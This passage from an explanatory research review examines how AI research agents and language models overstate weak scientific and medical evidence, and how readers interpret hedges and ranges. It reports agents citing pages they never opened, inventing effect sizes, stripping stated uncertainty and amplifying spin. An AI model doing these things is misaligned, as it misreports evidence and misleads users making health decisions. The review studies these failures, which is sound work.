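| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.30–2.55 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu | 2.49–2.70 | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| QUEST | 2.50–2.88 | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.05–3.27 | 85–93% | 22–35% |

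DR Tulu and QUEST are open research agents. Gemini Deep Research wrote the longest reports and usually cited the most documents. But citing more documents doesn't seem to cause smoothing, since reports with more citations scored about the same as others from the same system.

Singha Roy and colleagues describe three patterns that recur across systems. In the first, which they call unsupported composition, an agent combines separate findings into a conclusion that no source tested. One agent wrote that three techniques for making AI models cheaper to run would together prevent increases in response time. Each had reduced costs in some settings, but nobody had tested them in combination. In scope expansion, an agent turns a result from particular conditions into a general rule. Some image models based on self-attention needed less computing power in certain comparisons, but an agent wrote that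 such models are "much more computationally efficient" and less prone to overfitting. In premature closure, an agent presents an open problem as settled. One agent wrote that a training method "fundamentally resolves" the difficulty of learning from data that differ between institutions, but the sources showed only that the method reduces it.

The agents often hadn't read the sources they cited. On ResearcherBench, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, and an excerpt that short may well omit the sample size. Giving agents the full documents along with instructions to match their claims to the evidence reduced smoothing considerably.

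To check the scores, two of the researchers rated 73 claims without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score to 58% of the claims and were within one point of each other on 96%. GPT-5 gave the same score as the first rater on 56% and was within one point on 93%, so it agreed with the first rater about as well as the second rater did. This is modest agreement on a five-point scale. The first rater gave a 3 or higher to only 62% of the claims that GPT-5 scored 3 or higher, so the percentages in the table are rough.

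The ranking of the systems is more reliable than the percentages. As judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave higher scores than GPT-5, but they ranked the three systems in the sample in the same order as the human rater. The size of the differences is less certain, because the human rater's averages for Luna and Gemini Deep Research (1.96 and 2.71) were closer together than GPT-5's (1.71 and 3.04). Favouritism by GPT-5 toward another OpenAI model is not an obvious explanation, because the gap was at least as wide with the other two judges.

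SmoothScore measures overstatement in general, and many of its questions are about machine learning, where a small sample of participants is seldom the main concern. It also checks claims only against the documents that a report cites. If an agent cited the 40-student study to claim that the memory app works and left out the failed replication, the search for contrary evidence would miss the replication. The claim could then score well unless the original paper stressed how small its sample was.

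### What newer models do with medical evidence

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) gave models a harder task than MedEvidence does, because the models had to find the studies themselves. The researchers turned more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews into questions and tested systems on 268 recent ones. In the main test, they hid the reviews from the search tools so that no system could copy the answer. They split each system's conclusion into single facts, then measured the share of those facts that the review supported and the share of the review's facts that the conclusion covered. An F1 score combines the two.

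The best of the original eight systems, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, had an F1 of 0.337. GPT-6.1 Sol later reached 0.411, still far below the 0.95 that the reviewers' own conclusions scored. True statements that the review didn't mention also lowered the F1 score. Depending on the system and the setting, 45% to 84% of conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. This figure partly measures length, because long answers have more chances to include a contradiction, and GPT-5.1's conclusions contained about 50 facts each.

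The researchers read the logs of 20 attempts to find out what went wrong. In 18, the system made mistakes when combining the evidence, such as overstating the certainty of findings that were "very uncertain" or inventing effect sizes. Only six had search problems. The prompt had told the systems to give more weight to better evidence and to say explicitly when it was limited, so a lack of instructions doesn't explain the failures.

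Jung and colleagues also tested products that the public and doctors use, this time without hiding the reviews. Google's AI Overview contradicted the review on at least one fact in 56% of its answers, and OpenEvidence did so in 51%.

*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) examines more closely how agents express certainty, using 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Four open-weight models that run on a laptop searched the medical literature and wrote structured answers. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1, with points for the direction and size of the effect, the GRADE rating, wording that matches the rating, and harms.

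When the agents could find the review, their average scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.90. The agents rarely got the direction of the effect wrong, and they nearly always named a certainty rating within one level of the reviewers'. The most common fault was wording that didn't match the rating, which occurred in 19% to 33% of attempts, depending on the agent. Typically, the agent reported that the certainty was low and then stated the effect as fact. Of the mismatched answers, 78% were worded too strongly. This happened in 18% of answers even when the agent had read the review.

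The mismatches occurred in 48% of attempts when the evidence was of low certainty and 29% when it was moderate, but in 10% when it was high and 5% when it was very low. Agents therefore seem to keep reviewers' warnings that an effect is very uncertain, but often drop the milder "may" or "probably".

These scores mostly measure how well an agent reports a weighing that human reviewers have already done. The agents found the review in more than 80% of attempts but retrieved only about 5% of the studies it cites. When Gumus hid the reviews and limited searches to material available when the reviewers searched, average scores fell to between 0.32 and 0.57. Part of the drop came from the 43 of 160 attempts in which agents kept searching until they ran out of steps. Some information, such as the reviewers' combined estimate, may also have been impossible to reconstruct from abstracts.

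Without the review, the errors no longer went mainly in one direction. An AI coder examined 28 of these answers and found that 11 understated the certainty of the evidence and 9 overstated it. The sample was chosen to include many low-scoring answers, so these counts don't show how common each error is. They do suggest that the agents could not reliably judge the strength of the evidence.

Physicians have not yet checked the scoring of EvidenceAgentBench. A second model used as a judge found wording problems at almost the same rate. But in nearly half of the answers marked as too strongly worded, the agent had stated plainly that a treatment makes little or no difference, and not everyone would call that an overstatement. Gumus did not test any frontier models, so the results may not apply to the assistants most people use.

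When an assistant answers from memory, its answer may depend more on how well known a finding is than on how strong it is. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, Wang and Chen (2025) tested GPT-5 on questions from systematic reviews. The model answered 59% correctly when the review had few citations and 79% when the review had many. But findings that fail to replicate keep most of their citations, so a high citation count doesn't show that a finding is strong.

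An assistant can also leave the weighting to software. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a system of agents that finds studies, extracts their results and runs a random-effects meta-analysis. In a demonstration on whether messages written by language models are more persuasive than others, it narrowed 28 records down to 8 studies with 20 effect sizes. It also plotted effect size against sample size, which can reveal whether the small studies report suspiciously large effects. For the two app studies, this kind of calculation would give the small one less weight every time, however striking its result. The software still depends on the agents to find the right studies and copy the numbers correctly, and the weights don't account for bias.

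## Can models recognize weak evidence and still fail to say so?

When a model summarizes the study of 40 students as "memory-training apps improve memory", it may be unable to recognize that the evidence is weak, or it may recognize this but leave it out of its answer. The first problem requires better judgement, while different instructions or training might be enough to fix the second.

In the previous section, DeepSeek V3 overlooked the missing data and the wide confidence interval in the study of COVID-19 testing in schools, which looks like a failure to recognize weak evidence. But Gumus's agents often rated the certainty of the evidence as low and then stated the effect as fact in the same answer. Researchers can distinguish these two failures by asking a model directly about a weakness and checking whether the same weakness affects its other answers.

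### Spin in cancer trials

Spin is reporting that makes results look more favourable than the data support. If the app had made no significant difference on the main memory test, an abstract with spin might lead with the one subtest on which the app group did better. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) cites audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts of clinical trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis.

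Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested 22 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 30 pairs of abstracts that Isabelle Boutron's team had prepared for a 2014 experiment with human experts. Each original abstract described a cancer trial with no significant effect on any primary outcome, but overstated the treatment's benefit. Boutron's team rewrote each one without the spin, keeping it within 25 words of the original length, and replaced treatment names with labels such as "treatment A".

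One pair describes a trial of 400 breast cancer patients. The estimated rate of progression was 8% lower with treatment A than with the comparison treatment, but the confidence interval ran from 26% lower to 14% higher. The version with spin concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the comparison treatment, while the rewritten version concluded that it was "not more effective".

The models first read a short explanation of spin and answered yes or no to whether each abstract contained it. Their average accuracy was 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97% and GPT-4o mini 85%, while a few models gave the same answer for every abstract.

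In a separate prompt, the models rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, they rated the version with spin 3.38 points higher than the version without it. Boutron's experts, who were clinicians and cancer researchers, rated it only 0.71 points higher. Every model had a larger difference than the experts, including the six that had detected spin with more than 80% accuracy.

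The detection prompt described what to look for, but the rating prompt did not mention spin. A model may therefore find a weakness when asked but not check for it otherwise. The difference in ratings fell to 1.14 points when a single prompt asked for both judgements, which supports this interpretation.

The 3.38-point difference doesn't measure gullibility alone, because Boutron's team also changed which results the abstracts reported. In the breast cancer pair, only the version with spin said how long tumours kept responding (a median of 19.0 months with treatment A and 10.8 with the other), and the death rates appeared only in the rewritten version. "Not more effective" is also too strong a conclusion when the interval includes a 26% reduction, so some difference in ratings is reasonable. The comparison with the experts is more informative because they read the same abstracts as the models,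 but it uses raw points, and a rater who uses more of the scale will show a larger difference.

Thirty pairs from one field are also a small sample. Yun and colleagues repeated the tests with 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, and had GPT-4o write the versions without spin. Average detection accuracy fell to 60%, and the difference in benefit ratings fell to 1.99 points. Spin may have less influence in these fields, or GPT-4o may have failed to remove all of it. No human experts rated these abstracts, so we don't know whether people would have done better.

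### Does spin reach the plain-language summary?

The 22 models also explained each of the original 60 abstracts in language suitable for a fifth grader, using at most 300 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three of the models then rated the treatments' benefit from these summaries alone. They rated the benefit higher when the summarized abstract contained spin, by 2.47 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.59 for GPT-4o mini and 4.32 for OpenBioLLM 70B. In the follow-up with 150 abstracts, the differences were 0.80, 1.69 and 1.70.

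The summaries clearly retained something that affected the ratings, but it is hard to say how much spin they contained. The results depended more on which model judged the summaries than on which model wrote them. Spin had also affected all three judges' ratings more than the experts', so even a little in the summaries could have produced a large difference. No parents or patients read the summaries. Yun and colleagues note that their results don't show whether the models added to the spin or only passed it on.

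Detecting spin also takes more than one skill. One is recognizing outcome switching, in which researchers plan to measure one outcome and then report another. Ajdovec and colleagues gave four small open models pairs of planned and reported outcomes, such as "pain severity and knee range of motion" and "pain", and asked whether each pair matched. The best combination of three models was right 90% of the time. Always answering "no" would have been right about 79% of the time, because that share of the pairs did not match. Small models can therefore recognize this kind of spin to some extent, but older language models trained specifically for the task appear to do better.

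### Losing uncertainty that the source states

A model that summarizes an abstract with spin has to notice a weakness that the abstract plays down. The task should be easier when the source states its uncertainty openly. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested this with 1,200 documents from hospital records containing 9,184 phrases such as "possible pneumonia" or "no evidence of pneumonia". They sorted the phrases into five levels, from definitely absent to something to check for.

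GPT-OSS 120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 summarized the documents for clinicians and rewrote them for patients. The models often left out the condition. When they did mention it, they kept the original level of certainty in only 34% to 46% of cases and turned the phrase into a definite statement in 38% to 45%. They rarely added uncertainty.

The researchers then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash definitions of the five levels and asked it to classify 500 short extracts. It classified 78% of them correctly, although it had kept the original level for only 46% of the conditions it mentioned in summaries and 39% of those in patient versions. Du and colleagues conclude that the main problem is probably how much priority the model gives to preserving uncertainty while it shortens and polishes the text, rather than whether it can recognize that uncertainty.

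The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the classification task used short extracts with equal numbers from each level. The researchers also extracted the phrases automatically, and two reviewers judged only 82% of a sample to be correct. More than a third of the phrases are firm negatives such as "no evidence of pneumonia", so the results cover more than hedges. Still, the gap is large, and it appears in newer models than those in the spin study.

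Copying "possible" from a medical record is also much easier than judging the app study. If the abstract says only that 40 students took part and that the app improved memory, the model has to infer that the evidence is weak.

### Reading the strength of evidence inside a model

A model's answers may not reveal everything it has computed, so some researchers examine its internal activations instead. A language model processes text in layers, and in each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which depend on that token and the text before it.

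A linear probe is a simple statistical model that tries to predict something from these numbers. Suppose a language model used only two numbers per token, and the first tended to be higher after a well-supported claim. Given enough claims with known grades, the probe would learn to put a positive weight on the first number when predicting a high grade. With a longer list of activations h and several possible grades, the probe calculates the probability of grade k as

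p_k = exp(w_k · h + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h + b_j).

The probe learns the weights w_k and the constant b_k for each grade k, and the sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The language model stays unchanged. If the probe works on claims it hasn't seen, the activations contain information about the grade, but the model may not use that information when it writes.

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, used probes on 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. He collected 20,611 medical claims whose evidence was graded high, moderate, low or very low. He trained the probes on the models' last-token activations for 14,425 claims and tested them on 3,093 others. He also asked the models directly to grade the evidence behind each test claim.

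| Measure | Median for the probes | Median for the stated grades |
|---|---|---|
| Correct grades | 47% | 22% |
| Rank correlation with the true grade | 0.34 | –0.03 |

Random guessing would get 25% of the grades right. Giving the models eight examples did not improve their accuracy. The results for stated grades cover only 16 models, because the other six kept giving the same grade or did not follow the answer format.

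The accuracy figures make the probes look better than they are. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 had the grade "low", so always answering "low" would have scored 48.5%, slightly more than the median probe. The probes could learn from the training data that this grade was common, but the models stated their grades without that information. The rank correlations are a fairer comparison because they measure whether claims with stronger evidence tend to receive higher grades. The probes did moderately well by this measure, while the stated grades were almost useless.

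Probes did not work better on larger models. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had the highest AUC, 0.757 averaged over the four grades, compared with a median of 0.718 across all models. Within the Qwen3 family, the AUC fell to 0.704 at 14 billion parameters and was 0.725 at 32 billion. Models trained to reason at length scored about 0.02 lower than the others. If the probes were measuring an understanding of evidence, we would expect higher scores from more capable models. Tayebi Arasteh suggests instead that small models keep more of the surface wording in a form that a linear probe can read.

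### Was the probe only reading the words?

A probe can succeed without detecting the strength of evidence. If trials of new drugs were usually well run and trials of exercise usually were not, a probe could do well by detecting drug names. It would then classify a poorly run drug trial as strong evidence.

Tayebi Arasteh checked for this by training a classifier on the words and letter sequences in each claim, without using a language model. Its AUC was 0.789, higher than that of any probe. Adding the activations to the word-based classifier made it worse. Once he accounted for the word-based grades, the probe's predictions were not significantly related to the true grades in any model.

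The probes also failed to generalize to new material. The grades came from three systems, and probes trained on two of them had an AUC of only 0.52 on the third, about the same as guessing. On medical topics absent from the training data, the median AUC was 0.58. Within a single source of claims, where the writing style was similar, it was about 0.60, so the probes detected slightly more than the differences between sources.

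The grades themselves are also a problem. About 96% of the claims came from one database of trials, which scores each trial's risk of bias automatically. Tayebi Arasteh divided these trials into three bands and called the best "moderate", the middle "low" and the worst "very low". The models saw only a sentence about the result, not the trial's methods, and an expert given the same sentence might also struggle to guess the band.

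Finally, he changed the activations of six models along the direction that predicted the grade. This affected the models' stated certainty no more than changes in random directions did. The study therefore shows that the models' stated grades can't be relied on, but it is weak evidence that the models recognize the strength of evidence and fail to report it. A better test would keep the wording the same except for a detail that affects the strength of the evidence, such as 40 participants instead of 4,000.

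### Does training reward confident answers?

The spin and hospital-record studies suggest that models often recognize that evidence is weak but don't say so in their answers. Preference training may be one reason. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on comparisons between answers. Commonly, people or another model pick the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores higher. If the choices favour confident prose, the language model will learn to write it.

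Early evidence supports this explanation. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined models from 2023 and the data used to train such models. It identified preference training as a key cause of overconfident wording and found that human raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models by attaching a high or low confidence score to the same answer. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence version higher, even when the answer had lost the original comparison.

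Newer reward models have a similar bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one then at the top of a leading benchmark. The researchers added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to answers to questions in mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. All five preferred a wrong answer without the phrase to the same wrong answer with it. Adding the phrase to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong ones by an average of 22.6%.

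Fein and colleagues did not test whether language models trained with these reward models become overconfident. The hedge they used, "I'm not entirely sure", also gives the reader no information about the evidence. A reward model that penalizes it won't necessarily penalize "in a study of 40 students", which is more specific and more useful.

Preference training can also make a model hedge more. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, before and after training on another language model's preferences. Across three benchmarks, the trained model used "appears to be" and similar phrases 2.1 times as often as before, and "seems to be" 4.1 times as often. It had apparently learned the other model's stylistic preferences.

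These experiments make it plausible that preference training affects how cautiously a model writes, but whether it makes the model more or less cautious depends on what the raters or judges prefer. None of the experiments tested summaries of research. Differences in the preferences used to train the models could also help explain why GPT-6-astra toned down many more claims than Claude Opus 5.5 in the paragraph-revision test described earlier, but that is a guess.

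### Plain language and news style

A request for a short or simple answer may also lead a model to drop qualifications, and a request for a news story may lead it to adopt the confident tone of a headline. *From 'May' to 'Is'* tested requests for simpler text and for news writing on single sentences. Models either paraphrased a scientific finding or rewrote it as if for The New York Times. They also either paraphrased sentences from radiology reports or simplified them for patients. GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether each new sentence sounded more certain than the original, less certain or about the same. The table shows how often certainty changed in either direction.

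| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 38% | 44% | 26% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 75% | 29% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60% | 75% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43% | 58% | 31% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% | 69% | 38% | 26% |

All five models changed the certainty of findings more often when asked for news style than when asked to paraphrase. Since they rewrote the same findings each time, this is direct experimental evidence that the requested style affects certainty. Claude and Gemini often used verbs such as "discovered" and phrases typical of science journalism, while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the original "we find".

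Larger models also changed how certain findings sounded when writing in news style, but they didn't always exaggerate. Claude Opus 4.7 made 32% of the findings sound more certain and 24% less certain. Gemini 3.5 Flash made half of them sound more certain. GPT-5.4 made 15% sound more certain and 31% less certain.

Imitating journalists can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers applied the same measure to real news reports of these findings, certainty had changed in only 24% of cases, a lower rate than for any of the models. This is not a controlled comparison, because the journalists had other information and goals. But the models also changed certainty when told only to paraphrase, not to write like a journalist. These percentages are approximate, because human raters often disagreed about which of two sentences sounded more certain. GPT-5.4 mini agreed with their consensus somewhat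 better than the average individual rater did.

The evidence on simple language is mixed. For four of the five models, simplifying a radiology sentence changed its certainty less often than paraphrasing it did. But in the study by Du and colleagues, all three models preserved uncertainty less often in versions for patients than in summaries for clinicians. The results may differ because a single sentence leaves little to cut, while a whole document forces the model to choose what to keep. Du and colleagues changed both the audience and the task, so their results don't isolate the effect of simple language. The spin study doesn't isolate it either, because Yun and colleagues did not compare their fifth-grader summaries with ordinary ones.

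There is even less direct evidence that brevity is a cause. Dropping a hedge shortens a sentence, but *From 'May' to 'Is'* found that differences in length did not fully explain the changes in certainty.

### Repeating the abstract

Models may also copy the conventions of scientific writing. Thelwall found that claims were weakest in humanities and social science journals and strongest in mathematical and technical ones, where many results may need no hedge. A model could learn how confident each kind of article usually sounds and write that way regardless of the evidence. *From 'May' to 'Is'* discusses a similar explanation but does not test it. It does test whether models strengthen claims they already believe, and found no meaningful correlation between a model's belief in a claim and the change in certainty.

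A simpler possibility is that a model trusts the document it receives. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) compared Llama and Qwen3 models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The average ratio of how often a model sided with a user's statement to how often it sided with a document's fell from 1.19 to 0.85 for Llama and from 0.95 to 0.84 for Qwen3, so the trained models relied relatively more on documents. This doesn't show that they would believe a document over their own assessment of the evidence. But if a user supplies only an overconfident abstract and asks what it means, a model that repeats the abstract's conclusion may just be doing what the user asked.

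## What do readers take from hedges, numbers and caveats?

A model can show the user how weak the app study is by writing that the app "might" improve memory, giving the range from less than one point to 13, or mentioning that only 40 students took part. Each of these helps only if it leads the user to a more accurate conclusion. Researchers have tested how readers respond to such wordings, although mostly with official statistics or AI search answers rather than research findings.

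### Generic, past-tense and hedged conclusions

Peters and Chin-Yee advised developers to make models summarize results in the past tense. *Generics in science communication*, a later study by the same two researchers and three colleagues, tested how much the tense matters to readers. In the study, 432 people each read 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine, six as generic statements ("Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), six in the past tense and six with a hedge. The form of each conclusion varied at random between people. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how broadly each conclusion applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it (its "impact"). ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, both released in 2025, rated the same conclusions. The table shows the average change from the generic form, with people and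 models combined.

| Form | Breadth | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | –0.36 | +0.05 | –0.05 |
| Hedged | –0.30 | –0.14 | –0.07 |

Both forms made conclusions seem narrower, but only the hedge made them seem less credible. "X might work" is more likely to be true than "X works", so readers were probably judging the finding rather than the literal claim. The analysis combined two kinds of hedge, "might" and "the study suggests that", so it doesn't show which one reduced credibility.

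The 192 laypeople, who had at most an undergraduate degree, read generic statements more broadly than psychologists did (by 0.32 points) or biomedical researchers (by 0.48). The reported figures imply that the past tense lowered laypeople's breadth ratings by only about 0.25 points, compared with about 0.7 for psychologists. Putting a summary in the past tense may therefore do little to stop ordinary users from overgeneralizing. The two models' breadth ratings hardly changed with the tense. The models also rated generic statements as more credible than laypeople did, by 1.05 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.69 for DeepSeek.

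The researchers then asked which wording would best report a significant, medium-sized effect. Of the people who chose one, 64% preferred "this study suggests" and 6% preferred the generic form. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic form 52% of the time, and one of its responses included the explanation that hedging can "dilute the message". Many people disliked "might" because it conveys so little, and one pointed out that nobody needs a study to say that a treatment might work. Some people also criticized the past tense because "was effective" can suggest that a treatment has stopped working.

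These results show how people interpret wording, but not whether their conclusions were right. Reading the sentence about statins broadly may be justified, but reading a 40-person study that way would not be. Participants saw no sample sizes or other details to help them tell the difference. The laypeople were also unusually well educated, as 179 of the 192 had a bachelor's degree.

### Ranges and vague warnings

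Scientists and journalists often worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read only that the United Kingdom had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table shows the average effects across the four experiments as Cohen's d, compared with giving no uncertainty.

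| Outcome | Numerical range | Vague statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | –0.15 | –0.55 |
| Trust in its source | –0.03 | –0.21 |

Adding only the word "estimated" or "around" did not noticeably change how uncertain the numbers seemed. The researchers also ran a field experiment on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article. Giving the unemployment rate as "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" made it seem slightly more uncertain (d = 0.19) and had no significant effect on trust.

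In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with COVID-19 figures and 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague statement significantly reduced trust in the source. Neither wording increased trust, although some researchers hope that openness about uncertainty will do so.

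A loss of trust isn't always bad. The unemployment figure was accurate to within about 5%, so readers had good reason to keep trusting it. The app study's estimate of 7 points could easily be several times too high, so a summary should make readers trust it less. Giving a range may not do that. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the uncertainty, people's ratings of how uncertain the number was did not change significantly (p = 0.055). There may have been an effect, but if so, it was small. In a second experiment, Kerr and colleagues gave a forecast of 591 COVID-19 deaths a day. People who also saw a range from 371 to 1,081 rated the forecast as no more uncertain than people who saw no range did.

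Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that readers without context can't tell whether a range is wide or narrow. That is likely a problem with the app study, because few users would know whether 13 points on a memory test is a lot.

Average effects also hide differences between readers. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes studies in which 25% to 49% of participants thought a range showed honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% thought it showed the opposite. In small focus groups on breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused less-educated women and reduced their trust, while better-educated women generally wanted to see it.

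These experiments tested direct uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a number itself. Kerr and colleagues distinguish it from indirect uncertainty, which is about the quality of the evidence behind the number. A warning that nobody has replicated the app study, or that the comparison students knew they had received no training, expresses indirect uncertainty. Readers may respond differently to such a warning than to a numerical range.

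### When AI answers show uncertainty

Most experiments with AI answers examine uncertainty about whether the AI is right, rather than uncertainty about the finding it reports. An assistant can be certain that a paper reports a gain of 7 points even though the gain itself is very uncertain. Still, these experiments show how people react when an AI system expresses doubt.

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly. An exploratory analysis suggested that the hedges made people less likely to accept wrong answers. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues found that colour-coded highlighting helped users notice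 an AI search tool's mistakes and make more accurate decisions.

In Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), 4,927 American adults rated answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions. For one group, green highlighting marked statements that Google had found support for, and orange marked statements with conflicting evidence or none. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale and made people spend about five seconds less on each answer. Trust was 0.34 points lower when an answer had only orange highlighting than when it had both colours.

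Li and Aral conclude that highlighting reduces trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but their experiment doesn't show that marking well-supported statements reduces trust, because nobody saw green highlighting alone. Lower trust was also a sensible response to the orange highlighting, which the researchers had placed on claims that other web pages contradicted. Adding reference links raised trust by 0.09 points, and replacing one with a broken or irrelevant link made no significant difference. A summary that links to the app study may therefore seem more credible even to users who never open the paper.

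More detailed information about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people GPT-4o mini's answers to eight difficult medical questions. Half the answers were wrong. Marking uncertainty word by word increased agreement with the AI. Showing uncertainty for each reasoning step made people less likely to check other sources, apparently because they relied on the displayed uncertainty instead. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. But with about 48 people in each of the four groups, a simple comparison would have had 80% power only for effects of about d = 0.57 or larger, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

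In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026, *When Should I Trust This?*) found that showing an AI's confidence or its sources slightly changed how people judged its answers. These effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. In separate interviews, eight AI users disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some thought it was the probability that the answer was correct, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer. If a summary of the app study were labeled "85% confident", one user could therefore think that the app probably works and another that the summary matches the paper.

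### How likely is "likely"?

Words such as "likely" are open to interpretation. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent recalled that his team had written that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951. When he asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording.

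Readers disagree about what probability phrases mean even when an organization publishes definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested such phrases on people in 24 countries (*The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, 2014). Their estimates tended to be closer to 50% than the definitions allow, but printing the numerical range next to the phrase brought the estimates closer to the intended meaning.

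Language models need to choose these words well. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (July 2026), Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil tested nine models on simulated forecasts, each made up of 100 estimates of the probability of an event, such as a flood. For each forecast, the model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. The researchers scored each set of choices from 0 to 1 by whether stronger phrases went with higher numbers, and deducted points for phrases the model never used.

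For likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and the next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78. GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrase for the same forecast, and its choices closely matched published expert definitions, with an average error of 8 percentage points. For certainty, GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 and no model scored above 0.40. The models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" whatever the numbers were, and giving them the summary statistics directly didn't help.

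The low scores for certainty may partly reflect the test. Even in the least certain forecasts, the estimates had a standard deviation of at most about 7 percentage points, so there was little reason to call any of them "completely uncertain". A different measure of uncertainty raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57. The experiment also tested only how models turn numbers into words. Even if a model uses "very likely" exactly as experts define it, its users may take the phrase to mean 65%.

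### Does "40 students" make readers cautious?

Stating the sample size in a summary helps readers judge a finding only if they know how much a small sample matters, and even researchers often don't. In *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers* (1971), Tversky and Kahneman asked 84 people at psychology meetings to suppose that an experiment with 20 participants had given a significant result (z = 2.23), and to estimate the probability that a further group of 10 would give a significant result by itself on a one-tailed test. The typical answer was 85%, but a reasonable estimate is about 48%.

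The right answer is about 48%. If the first estimate was exactly right, a group half the size should give a z of about 2.23 × √(10/20) = 1.58, just below the 1.645 needed for significance. Only nine of the 84 gave an answer between 40% and 60%. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people expect even a small sample to resemble the population closely. Someone who believes this has no reason to read "40 students" as a warning.

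The two psychologists found a similar problem among undergraduates in *Subjective Probability* (1972). They described two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15, and asked which would have more days on which over 60% of the babies were boys. By chance alone, this would happen on about 7% of days at the larger hospital and 15% at the smaller one. But 53 of the 95 students said the numbers would be about the same, and the rest split evenly between the two hospitals.

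These questions require people to reason about probabilities, which is harder than noticing that one study is larger than another. In *Intuitive t Tests* (2007), Obrecht, Chapman and Gelman gave undergraduates the ratings of pairs of products and asked how confident they were that one was better. The number of raters affected their confidence, but much less than the average rating did, even though the researchers had chosen the differences so that both should matter equally. The students gave even less weight to how much the ratings varied.

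If people read research summaries the way they read product ratings, stating the sample size would help, but not enough. Readers would still give more weight to the app study's large effect than to its small sample of 40 students. But product ratings are more familiar than clinical or psychological results, so stating the sample size could influence readers of a summary more or less than it influences readers of ratings.

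### The case against heavy hedging

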